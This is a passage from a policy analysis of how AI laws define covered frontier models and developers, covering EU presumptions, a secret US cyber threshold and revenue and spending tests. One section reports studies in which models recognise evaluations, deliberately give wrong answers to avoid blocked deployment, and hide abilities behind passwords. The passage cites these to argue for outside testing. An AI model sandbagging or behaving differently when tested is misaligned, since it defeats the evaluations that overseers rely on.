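The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models "widely deployed for at least 12 months". Either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities can show this. The Forum wrote the definition to decide who may join and kept it broad so that more companies could contribute.

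In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular outside audits of leading developers. Their definition covers general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. They think the main difference from the Forum's definition is that theirs includes systems, meaning models together with the software around them, such as tools for browsing or running code.

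Both definitions compare a model with the best performance of a year earlier. Suppose the best model scores 60 in January 2027 and 70 in January 2028. In January 2028, a model would need to score at least about 60 to count as a frontier system.

If progress speeds up and the best model scores 90 in January 2028, the class still starts at 60, so it includes models up to 30 points behind the leader. A year later the bar rises to 90, and every model below that leaves the class. If progress stalls at 70, the bar reaches 70 in January 2029. A model that scores 69 then drops out, although it is almost as capable as the leader. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and that faster progress would leave many.

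In a long stall, small differences in wording change which systems are covered. Under the "year behind" definition, any rival that reaches 70 joins the class, so the number of covered systems can grow again as competitors catch up. The Forum's definition requires a model to outperform the others. A rival that only matches the leader does not qualify, and once that rival has been widely deployed for a year, the leader no longer qualifies either. Read literally, the definition would then cover no models, even with two equally powerful ones on the market. Changing the wording to "matches or outperforms" would avoid this.

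Saturated benchmarks can produce the same effect without a real stall. When several models score near 100 percent, the test no longer separates them, and the regulator needs a harder one. Whoever picks the benchmarks therefore strongly influences who is covered.

The best argument for a relative definition is that people understand new systems least. Brundage and colleagues give this as a reason to audit the most capable systems first, and lessons from those audits can help developers whose models reach the same level later. But a model that could help make a weapon in 2027 can still do so in 2029, when better models have pushed it out of the class, and defences may or may not have improved by then. A relative definition suits a law meant for learning about new capabilities, but controlling a particular danger also requires either an absolute test or a rule that models found dangerous stay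 covered.

A developer can plan its own compute use, but when it starts training, it can't know what its competitors will have released by the time it finishes. Brundage and colleagues concede that proxies such as compute are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also want any threshold written into rules to be easy to change.

### The EU: presumption, rebuttal and designation

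The EU AI Act combines a relative definition with a compute threshold and designation. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to that class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Articles 51 and 52 then set out how the European Commission establishes this:

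1. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.
2. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will.
3. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
4. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.
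5. The Commission may also designate a model by its own decision or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses criteria in Annex XIII, which include parameters, training data, benchmark results and the number of business users.
6. A developer whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment, at the earliest six months after the decision.

The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class. It may adjust the thresholds through secondary legislation, without a full amendment of the Act.

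A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might perform no better than models from two years before. It would still be presumed to belong to the class, but its developer could submit test results and ask to have the model removed. The presumption places the burden of proof on the developer, so a developer that has run no tests has no evidence to support such a request. This avoids the main weakness of a pure capability rule, which is that it rewards developers for not knowing what their models can do.

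Designation is better at removing models that shouldn't be covered than at adding models that should, unless the scientific panel has the staff and access to look for strong models below the compute threshold. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations that matches the leaders falls within Article 51 because of its capabilities, but no presumption applies, so in practice the Commission may have to notice the model and make the case itself. Developers hold the evidence in both situations, but only one seeking release from designation has a motive to present it, while one below the threshold has a motive to keep quiet.

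### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

The current US order relies on designating models and does not presume that a model is covered because of its compute. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of military networks, makes this determination after consulting other officials.

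A separate voluntary framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer may give the government access before release. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that raised concern solely because of its knowledge of pathogens.

The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the classified process to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" either, and warns of gaps if the criteria are narrow or major developers do not take part.

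The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. It also reports that the threshold is classified, though the order does not classify the framework itself. An official said the White House would still not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The next day, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that there were no plans to publish the framework, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished.

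| Part of the decision | Public? |
|---|---|
| The agencies involved and the role of the NSA Director | Yes |
| The focus on cyber capabilities | Yes |
| The right to ask whether a model qualifies | Yes |
| The benchmark tests | No, classified |
| The score or ability that brings a model into the class | No, classified |
| The framework's detailed procedures | No, though the order does not classify them |

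Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the reviews would focus on top-tier products from US developers and exempt cheaper AI software. If that is right, whether a system is reviewed would depend partly on how it compares with other systems and partly on whether its developer is American.

Keeping the cyber test secret is reasonable, because publishing it would help developers tune their models to it and might reveal what the NSA itself can do. The commentary in Semafor adds that the government gains a head start on offensive and defensive uses, which it would want to keep private. But the government could publish a threshold without publishing the test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds,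 such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests a public compute or capability screen alongside classified tests. A compute screen, at least, would reveal almost nothing about the NSA's methods.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the companies that have read the rules are big ones, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small developer can ask about a finished or half-finished model, but it can't plan around a threshold it has never seen. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. The order is less clear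 about who applies the standard than this criticism implies. The sentence after the threshold assigns the determination to the Director, but under the framework "the Federal Government" decides with the developer whether a given model qualifies.

A secret threshold can work in a voluntary scheme, but it is much harder to defend in a mandatory one, where companies could face penalties under a rule they cannot read. The American AI Security Act would make NSA review compulsory. According to MeriTalk, it would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered foundation models". Those regulations could give developers a definition they can read, unless the department simply refers them to the classified benchmark.

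### The circularity objection

An absolute definition has the difficulty that the opening chapter described briefly: a model must undergo evaluation before anyone can tell whether it must undergo evaluation. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The law requires an evaluation only of models that have a certain dangerous capability.
2. Nobody can find out whether a model has the capability without evaluating it.
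3. A developer can comply with a duty only if it can find out in time that the duty applies.
4. A developer must therefore carry out the evaluation to learn whether the law requires it.

The duty then adds nothing for a careful developer, which has already done the work.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is too strong. Although full evaluation may be the only way to be sure what a model can do, compute, the abilities of an earlier version and a quick test all provide some evidence beforehand. A legislature can also change the first premise to cover models that might have the capability, as the EU presumption effectively does. Or it can weaken the third premise by holding developers responsible for what they should have known. A clause dropped from SB 1047 took roughly this approach by covering models that could reasonably be expected to match a given performance. This leaves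 developers uncertain, because a court would decide years later what they should have expected.

The objection also applies only when the capability is what makes evaluation mandatory. If the capability instead triggers stronger security or a delayed release, and another criterion decides who must test, the rule is not circular.

### A cheap filter, then a screening, then a full review

The usual reply is to add a second stage to the compute filter from the opening chapter. Models above the compute threshold go through a short, standard set of capability tests, and the results determine which of them need a full review.

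The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill that lapsed, shows how a statute could do this. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were available to US users and were either general-purpose or designed for outputs in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters or cybersecurity. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation, which the developer would have run before deployment, submitting the results to the office. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks.

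The bill's evaluation would have measured the risk a model adds. The office would have set a baseline for how far a person could get towards, say, a chemical weapon without the model, and compared it with how far they could get with the model's help. The bill would also have let the government review a model whose test results looked harmless. That is a sensible protection against weak screening, although it gives developers less certainty.

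An example with invented figures shows what a staged rule saves and risks. Forty models pass the compute filter, and four of them are dangerous. Screening costs $300,000 per model, detects 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. A full review costs $20 million, as in the earlier example.

Screening all forty models costs $12 million. The screen flags 3.2 dangerous and 3.6 harmless models on average, and fully reviewing those 6.8 costs $136 million. The staged rule therefore costs $148 million, compared with $800 million for fully reviewing all forty, but it misses 0.8 dangerous models on average.

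Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much damage a dangerous model does. If the damage is $500 million and a review would prevent four-fifths of it, missing 0.8 dangerous models costs $320 million, so the staged rule is better. Above about $1.02 billion in damage per dangerous model, reviewing everything is cheaper. People who fear catastrophes costing tens of billions of dollars therefore have reason to be wary of screening unless it misses very few dangerous models.

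The reply to the circularity objection is sound, but it depends mostly on the screening test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) still described better automated tests, which could flag worrying models before expensive assessments, as work in progress.

### Whether the tests can carry legal duties

A capability score depends on both the model and the test set-up. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on repairing real faults in open-source software. It fixed 1.3 percent of the faults when it received retrieved code files and had to write the repair directly, and 12.5 percent when it had an interface for searching, editing and running code. A legal threshold of 5 percent would have covered the model only under the second set-up.

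Elicitation is the testers' term for trying to bring out a model's full ability. Better tools, more attempts, longer reasoning and the removal of refusals can all raise a model's score. A statute that relies on test results must therefore at least specify how much effort testers have to make, or tell a regulator to do so. A fixed testing procedure makes results comparable but soon becomes outdated, because users find better tools after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that, for this reason, an assessment made at a single point, such as just before deployment, can quickly become incomplete.

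This makes a positive result much better evidence than a negative one. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network has shown that it can, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it. Legislators can fairly safely attach duties to a positive result, but they should be more careful about exemptions based on a negative one, including the rebuttal in the EU.

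Negative results are even weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. This means that, given one record of each kind, it would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

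Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, altered models' written reasoning to strengthen or weaken the belief that the situation was a test. Models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, when they believed they were being tested. In one set-up, where a model could learn from a document that doing too well at chemistry might prevent its deployment, OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers. A statutory capability threshold would create a similar situation. However, the researchers designed the set-up to provoke such behaviour, so the result doesn't show how common it is in ordinary tests.

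A developer could also make its model underperform. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while maintaining their general scores, and the models largely succeeded. They also trained models to hide an ability until the user entered a password. Volkswagen similarly used software that reduced its cars' emissions only when it detected an emissions test. If a low score spares a company an expensive review, the law should let someone other than the company run or repeat the test, with access to the model's internals and training records.

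These experiments used models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models are more capable, which probably makes the problem worse, and Brundage and colleagues expect strategic underperformance to become more likely as capabilities grow. The tests are good enough to trigger further scrutiny, but a low score on one of them does not yet justify exempting a model from all duties.

### OpenAI's own threshold: GPT-6 Astra

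Developers already apply absolute capability thresholds to themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical levels for several kinds of risk. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development as well for those that reach Critical.

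On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations.

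OpenAI found its own model above the threshold, and it raised that possibility more than three weeks before it decided. The case answers a common criticism of capability thresholds, that no company would ever make such a finding. Legislators could write the same "cannot rule out" standard into a statute, which would then cover a model unless its developer can show that the model lacks the capability. Missing evidence would be a reason for caution, so a developer would gain nothing from testing too little.

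The case has limits as a template for law. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the process and chose the consequences, and it can revise all of them. It also released the model despite its Critical status, but restricted who could use the full cyber capabilities. A definition can establish that a model is dangerous enough for scrutiny, but the statute must separately set out what has to happen next. Competitors with different thresholds may also classify equally capable models differently, which a common legal definition would prevent.

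### Specialised biological models

Most of these definitions, and both American compute definitions, cover only general models. Some powerful biological models are not general. They learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and they can propose new sequences. They would do badly on general benchmarks, so a relative definition leaves them out no matter how useful they might be to someone making a pathogen.

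Evo 2, for example, is a model with 40 billion parameters that Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2025). If each letter counts as a token, the formula from the previous chapter gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about 2% of the 10^26 threshold.

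Genome language models can already help design working viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used them to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team built and tested several hundred of the designs, and 16 produced viable viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and the researchers had the skills and equipment to make and test them, so the result does not show that a novice could use such a model to make a human pathogen.

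Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold for such models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, developers had to report models trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded this lower threshold by a factor of about 22. A developer could avoid it by mixing in other data, as described in the previous chapter.

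The 2024 Senate bill also named biological models but applied the same limit of 10^26 operations to them, so a biological model would have needed about 45 times Evo 2's compute to be covered. The EU can't use its power of designation to cover such a model either, because that power applies only to general-purpose models.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, one based on general capabilities and others on particular risks, with any one enough for a system to qualify. That seems the better design, as long as each duty suits the developers it applies to. University laboratories and non-profit institutes build many biological models, and a review designed for a large AI company could cost them more than the whole project.

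Training data may be a better trigger than compute. To reduce the risk of misuse, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. A law could require screening of any biological model trained on such genomes, whatever its size. Developers know what data they will use before training begins, and that data is much more closely related to the feared harm than compute is. The rule would also have to cover anyone who later fine-tunes a published model on the excluded genomes, and that person may be much harder to find than the original developer.

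## Developer size: revenue and spending tests, alone and combined with compute

A legislature can base a developer's duties on the company's size as well as on its model's compute and capability, and most of the recent American texts do so in part. Under these texts, developers above the compute threshold have a basic set of duties, and the larger ones have more.

Lawmakers use size tests for two purposes. One is to exempt developers that could not afford to comply, such as the university laboratories that build biological models, and revenue is reasonable evidence of what a developer can pay. The other is to identify developers at the frontier, on the theory that only an organisation spending enormous sums can build the most advanced systems. Spending on AI is better evidence than revenue of what a developer may be building.

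### The case for regulating companies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating the company rather than the model, because companies change much more slowly. Ball reports that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, sometimes for an announced feature and sometimes for something closer to a bug fix. If models one day learn continuously from use, it will be even harder to tell one model from the next. Rules for a company could cover every model it builds, including those it does not release, as well as its research practices and security.

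*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its central claim is that much of the risk comes from a developer's conduct and not from any one model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to catch such failures. Testing the company's latest model would not reveal any of these problems.

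Models that may look acceptable alone could also be dangerous together. In one example, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. A model with hidden bad tendencies can also cause damage elsewhere in the company if the developer uses it to train its successors or to watch for intruders.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because a widely used AI system needs constant monitoring for new attacks. US law regulates medicines mainly product by product, because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous.

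A company test can also cover the strong small models that a compute threshold misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini. They thought it unlikely to have crossed 10^26 operations, yet it matched the larger o1 in mathematics and programming months after o1 appeared.

This argument is convincing for duties about security, staff and internal controls. It is less conclusive for pre-deployment evaluation, because someone must still test a particular system at a particular time. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered developers disclose new capabilities at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or risk. This avoids defining a "new model", but someone must judge which gains are substantial.

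They also separate the test that brings a company under a law from the duties that follow. A law can use a model's training compute as the test and still impose duties on the whole company, which they consider a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part, because a large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models.

### The alternative of regulating uses

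Some critics would put less weight on developers. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in every industry that applies AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to manage it alone. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call them "wholly incomplete" because they don't address the markets for data, cloud computing and app stores that AI depends on.

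Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the first kind of criticism by pointing to HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments if they used AI in decisions that materially affected, for example, someone's access to a job. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Rules on use can therefore burden far more companies than rules on developers. Users also have little chance of detecting a flaw that arose in training, such as a tendency to deceive them.

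The Texas bill was unusually broad, so it is weak evidence against a narrow rule, such as one for hospitals or power grids. Howell's position is consistent with a legislature making a hospital responsible for how it uses a model and the developer responsible for testing it.

### Small companies, unprofitable companies and restructured companies

The most serious objection to a size test is that a small company may build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies may not be adequate, and that they have no very good answer for the rest.

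Ball himself estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as training methods improve and computing costs fall. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop would cost $100 million a year later and $10 million after two years. Even if costs fell only fivefold a year, it would cost $40 million after two years, so a company could reproduce it while staying far below a $1 billion spending test.

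The reply is that the largest developers usually reach a given capability first. Ball describes regulation of the frontier as giving the state a preview of what many others will soon have. On his figures, the preview lasts a year or two, which is time to repair software or tighten controls on laboratory supplies. This is useful only if the government learns what the tests found and acts on it. The preview also does not address the small company's model when that arrives. If a danger persists after the frontier has moved on, a size test needs to be combined with a capability test.

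A second problem is that revenue measures commercial success. A company can spend billions on research before it has anything to sell, and one that gives its model away may earn far less than one that charges for access, yet reach more people. A revenue test therefore treats a developer as smaller if it gives its model away. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely avoid this problem by proposing to count spending on research or computing. Their argument supports company tests in general but gives little support to the revenue tests that the states adopted.

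A spending test also has a weakness, because someone has to decide which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause counts spending on work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with broad abilities comparable to human cognition, but a company could argue for years about what its research aimed at. The test avoids the problem of counting operations but still needs a definition of the technology to determine which spending to include.

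A developer might also restructure, dividing its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends enough to qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that other fields of law already deal with this. Courts can disregard the separation between a company and its owners when someone abuses it, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking rules depend on who controls whom. They add that such a manoeuvre would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They are probably right about crude evasion, but litigation over corporate structure takes time, and if a law requires testing before release, it must be clear by then who is covered. A clause that adds affiliates' figures together settles most cases without a court.

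Ball himself also worries that regulation aimed at particular companies could fall under their influence. A regulator that deals with five or ten firms and depends on them for technical knowledge may come to adopt their views. He proposes letting several private bodies, overseen by government, compete to certify developers that volunteer. Developers may prefer the most lenient certifier, but his proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract them.

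### Why add a size test to a compute threshold?

Training costs keep most small companies below a compute threshold, but more of them will cross it as computing gets cheaper. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models will come from small companies. A size test lets a legislature exempt these companies from the most expensive duties without raising the compute threshold.

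A size test can determine whether a law covers a developer at all, or only whether a covered developer has additional duties. Under the first approach, a small company with a dangerous model has no duties. Under the second, it still has to publish a model report and report accidents. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act take the second approach, which reduces the harm done by a badly chosen dollar threshold.

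### The tests side by side

California's SB 53 calls a developer large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, instead covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, agreed amendments replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. Illinois modeled its legislation on California's act and appears to have kept the $500 million threshold.

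The June federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan also used a single threshold, annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In July, the FRONTIER Act replaced that threshold with two tiers, each with a revenue condition and a spending condition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a test in June 2026 that a company can meet through either revenue or spending.

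| Text | Size test | Period |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Revenue over $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Revenue over $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently the same as California's | Apparently the same |
| June 2026 federal draft | Revenue over $500 million | One year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Revenue over $50 million **and** AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months, added together |
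| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Revenue over $5 billion **and** AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months, added together |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | AI revenue over $500 million **or** research spending over $1 billion | One year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | AI research and development spending over $1 billion | Preceding year, or planned for the current one |

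The three state laws and both federal texts apply these tests to developers of models above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause has no compute condition.

The federal amounts are three-year totals. The large tier requires an average of about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in spending, and the very large tier requires about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. The large tier's revenue condition is so low that spending will usually determine whether a developer qualifies.

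A three-year total also reacts slowly to growth. Suppose a developer's revenue over three years is $100 million, $400 million and $1.5 billion, while it spends $1 billion, $3 billion and $7 billion on AI. It has spent $11 billion, but its revenue totals only $2 billion, so it doesn't yet count as very large and needs no licensed outside body to assess its risk controls. If its revenue is $5 billion in the fourth year, the total for the latest three years reaches $6.9 billion and the company qualifies. By then it may have released several generations of models. The bill checks the totals on the first day of every month, which is quicker than waiting for a calendar year to end, but a shorter period would reduce the delay more.

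Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause is the only forward-looking one in the table. A new company that raises $3 billion in January and plans to spend half of it by December is covered in January. Under SB 53, the same company counts as large only in the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

The proposals also differ in what they count as revenue or spending. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count all of a company's revenue, so a supermarket chain that trains one large model would have its grocery sales counted. Anthropic's proposal instead counts revenue from AI. The spending test in the text from the US House of Representatives covers amounts paid or incurred for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats them in its accounts. A developer that pays $1.5 billion for chips and writes off the cost over five years therefore can't claim to have spent only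 $300 million this year.

The list doesn't mention the cost of running models for customers, so a company that trains models and serves customers on the same chips will have to divide the bill, with some freedom in how. The definition also covers AI of every kind, so spending on self-driving cars or product recommendations counts toward a tier meant for frontier models. It includes spending on safety tests and security too, which could in theory discourage a developer just below the threshold from testing more, although the effect is likely to be small at these amounts.

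### What "and" and "or" do

A law that joins two tests with "and" never covers more developers than either test alone, and one that joins them with "or" never covers fewer. For example, of twenty developers above the compute threshold, twelve might pass a revenue test, ten a spending test, and eight both. The heavier duties would then apply to eight developers under "and" and to 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 under "or".

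Of the six developers that meet only one of the two tests, four have high revenue but spend little on AI. Some of these will be established businesses trying out the technology, and the advantage of requiring both tests is that it excludes them. This answers the concern of Bommasani and colleagues that a generic size test would cover large companies from other industries. The other two developers spend heavily on AI but have little revenue. They may be close to the frontier, so there is the least reason to exempt them from a law about catastrophic risk.

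Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act without changing the amounts would be a mistake, however. Any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years would count as large, regardless of its spending. That threshold makes sense alongside the $1 billion spending condition, but would be very low on its own. Anthropic uses "or" with a revenue threshold that is thirty times higher on a yearly basis and counts only AI revenue.

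### Counting affiliates

SB 53 adds a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning any entity that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same owner, whether directly or through other companies. The FRONTIER Act adds up revenue and spending in the same way. Its definition of an affiliate covers the same three relationships, but it mentions only control "through an intermediary", not direct control.

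A parent company that directly owns all of an AI developer's shares is the clearest case of an affiliate, yet the bill's definition, read literally, could exclude it because there is no intermediary. A court might well reject that reading because it defeats the clause's purpose. But a developer could use the argument to delay an audit. Inserting "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the ambiguity.

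Even a sound affiliate clause counts another company's revenue only if control links that company to the developer. A cloud company might hold a minority stake in a start-up and supply it with chips worth $1 billion in exchange for shares. The cloud company doesn't control the start-up, so the start-up's total excludes the cloud company's revenue. The start-up could also dispute whether it "paid or incurred" anything, since no money changed hands. A legislature could prevent that dispute by counting computing power at its market price, whoever pays for it.

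### Four invented developers

The following companies and their figures are invented. Except for the subsidiary's parent, each company earns all its revenue from AI and spends its entire research budget on AI.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue: past year / 36 months | AI spending: past year / 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $12 billion / $20 billion | $15 billion / $28 billion |
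| Heavily funded start-up, one year old | 2 × 10^26 | $30 million / $30 million | $1.5 billion / $1.5 billion |
| Foreign open-weight developer | 9 × 10^25 | $800 million / $1.3 billion | $900 million / $2 billion |
| Small subsidiary of a supermarket group | 1.5 × 10^26 | $10 million / $30 million | $400 million / $1.1 billion |

The supermarket group earns $40 billion a year, owns the subsidiary directly and does no other work on AI. The foreign developer lets anyone download its weights and plans to spend $900 million again this year. The next table shows the outcome for each. "Basic duties" apply to every developer above the compute threshold and mainly involve publishing model reports and reporting incidents. The outcomes for Anthropic's proposal are based on its size test alone.

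| Developer | State laws on California's pattern | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's size test | Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Large: full duties | Very large: full duties | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered, through spending | Covered |
| Foreign open-weight developer | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, through revenue | Not covered |
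| Subsidiary | Large, through the group's revenue | Large if the parent is an affiliate, otherwise basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |

Every test covers the large laboratories, so the choice of test matters only for companies that are large by one measure and small by another.

The start-up's treatment under the state laws and the federal bill is hard to defend. It has trained a model at twice the compute threshold and spent $1.5 billion in a year, but it does not need a safety framework or an audit because it has few customers. New York's original test would very probably have covered it. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would reach the revenue limit after earning another $20 million. If it kept earning $30 million a year, that would take about eight months, and it would then count as a large developer even if its models had not changed.

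The usual reason for exempting a start-up is cost, but that reason is weak for the kind of mandated transparency that Bailey (2026), in *Regulating the Frontier*, considers the right starting point. If a framework and a yearly audit cost this company $3 million, another invented figure, they would take up 0.2 percent of its spending. A duty that delayed each release by months could hurt it much more, since a company with little revenue depends on its investors' money. A revenue exemption is therefore easier to justify for a bar on release than for the duties to which legislators have attached it.

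The foreign developer is not covered because its model is 10 percent below the compute threshold, and no change to the revenue tests in the state laws or the federal bill would bring it in. According to Mondaq, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so being foreign does not exempt it, at least on paper. Anthropic's test would cover it based on revenue, provided that no compute condition excludes it first. A legislator worried about misuse would want the developer covered, since anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it, but one worried about burdening companies behind the frontier might not.

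Either way, a size test would be hard to enforce against this company. An American regulator can't easily inspect the books of a private company abroad, and a government that supplies cheap electricity or chips lowers the company's recorded spending without making the model any weaker. Compute is hard to verify too, but outsiders can at least count an open-weight model's parameters, which gives them one of the two numbers they need to estimate its training compute.

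Affiliate rules are meant for cases like the subsidiary, which has very little revenue of its own but has a parent that could pay for any audit in the table of laws. California's rule handles this case correctly, and the FRONTIER Act would too if not for the gap in its definition. The two tests based on yearly AI spending leave the subsidiary out. That is tolerable if the purpose is to find the companies at the very front, but less so if a model above 10^26 operations is itself a reason for closer scrutiny.

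Deleting the revenue condition from the FRONTIER Act's large tier would correct two of these results. The start-up would be large because it has spent $1.5 billion, and the subsidiary would be large because it has spent $1.1 billion itself, regardless of how a court read the affiliate clause. The large laboratory's classification would not change. The additional companies would all have trained a frontier model and spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years, so few could plausibly claim that they can't afford an audit. The foreign developer would remain uncovered without a lower compute threshold or a separate test of capability or spending.

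Revenue would still be useful for setting penalties, though the bill does not use it for this. The maximum penalty for breaking the bill's transparency and reporting rules is $1 million per violation for every developer, and each day counts as a new violation. At that rate, thirty days of penalties would add up to the start-up's entire revenue for the year but less than one day's revenue for the large laboratory.

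## Model, modification and deployment: what is reviewed and when

A law that picks out the right developers must still specify what they submit for review and when. Compute thresholds apply to trained models, and size tests apply to companies. But customers mostly use products built around a model, and developers change those products often. By the time the public can use a model, the developer's staff may have been using it for months.

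### Weights or the whole product

In the narrow sense, a model is its weights plus the code that runs them. A system adds what the developer builds around the model: instructions included in every conversation, filters that stop dangerous requests or answers, tools such as a web browser, and permission to use those tools. The same weights can power both a chat assistant that only writes text and an agent that logs in to a company's servers. Tam advises companies to consider restricting such permissions.

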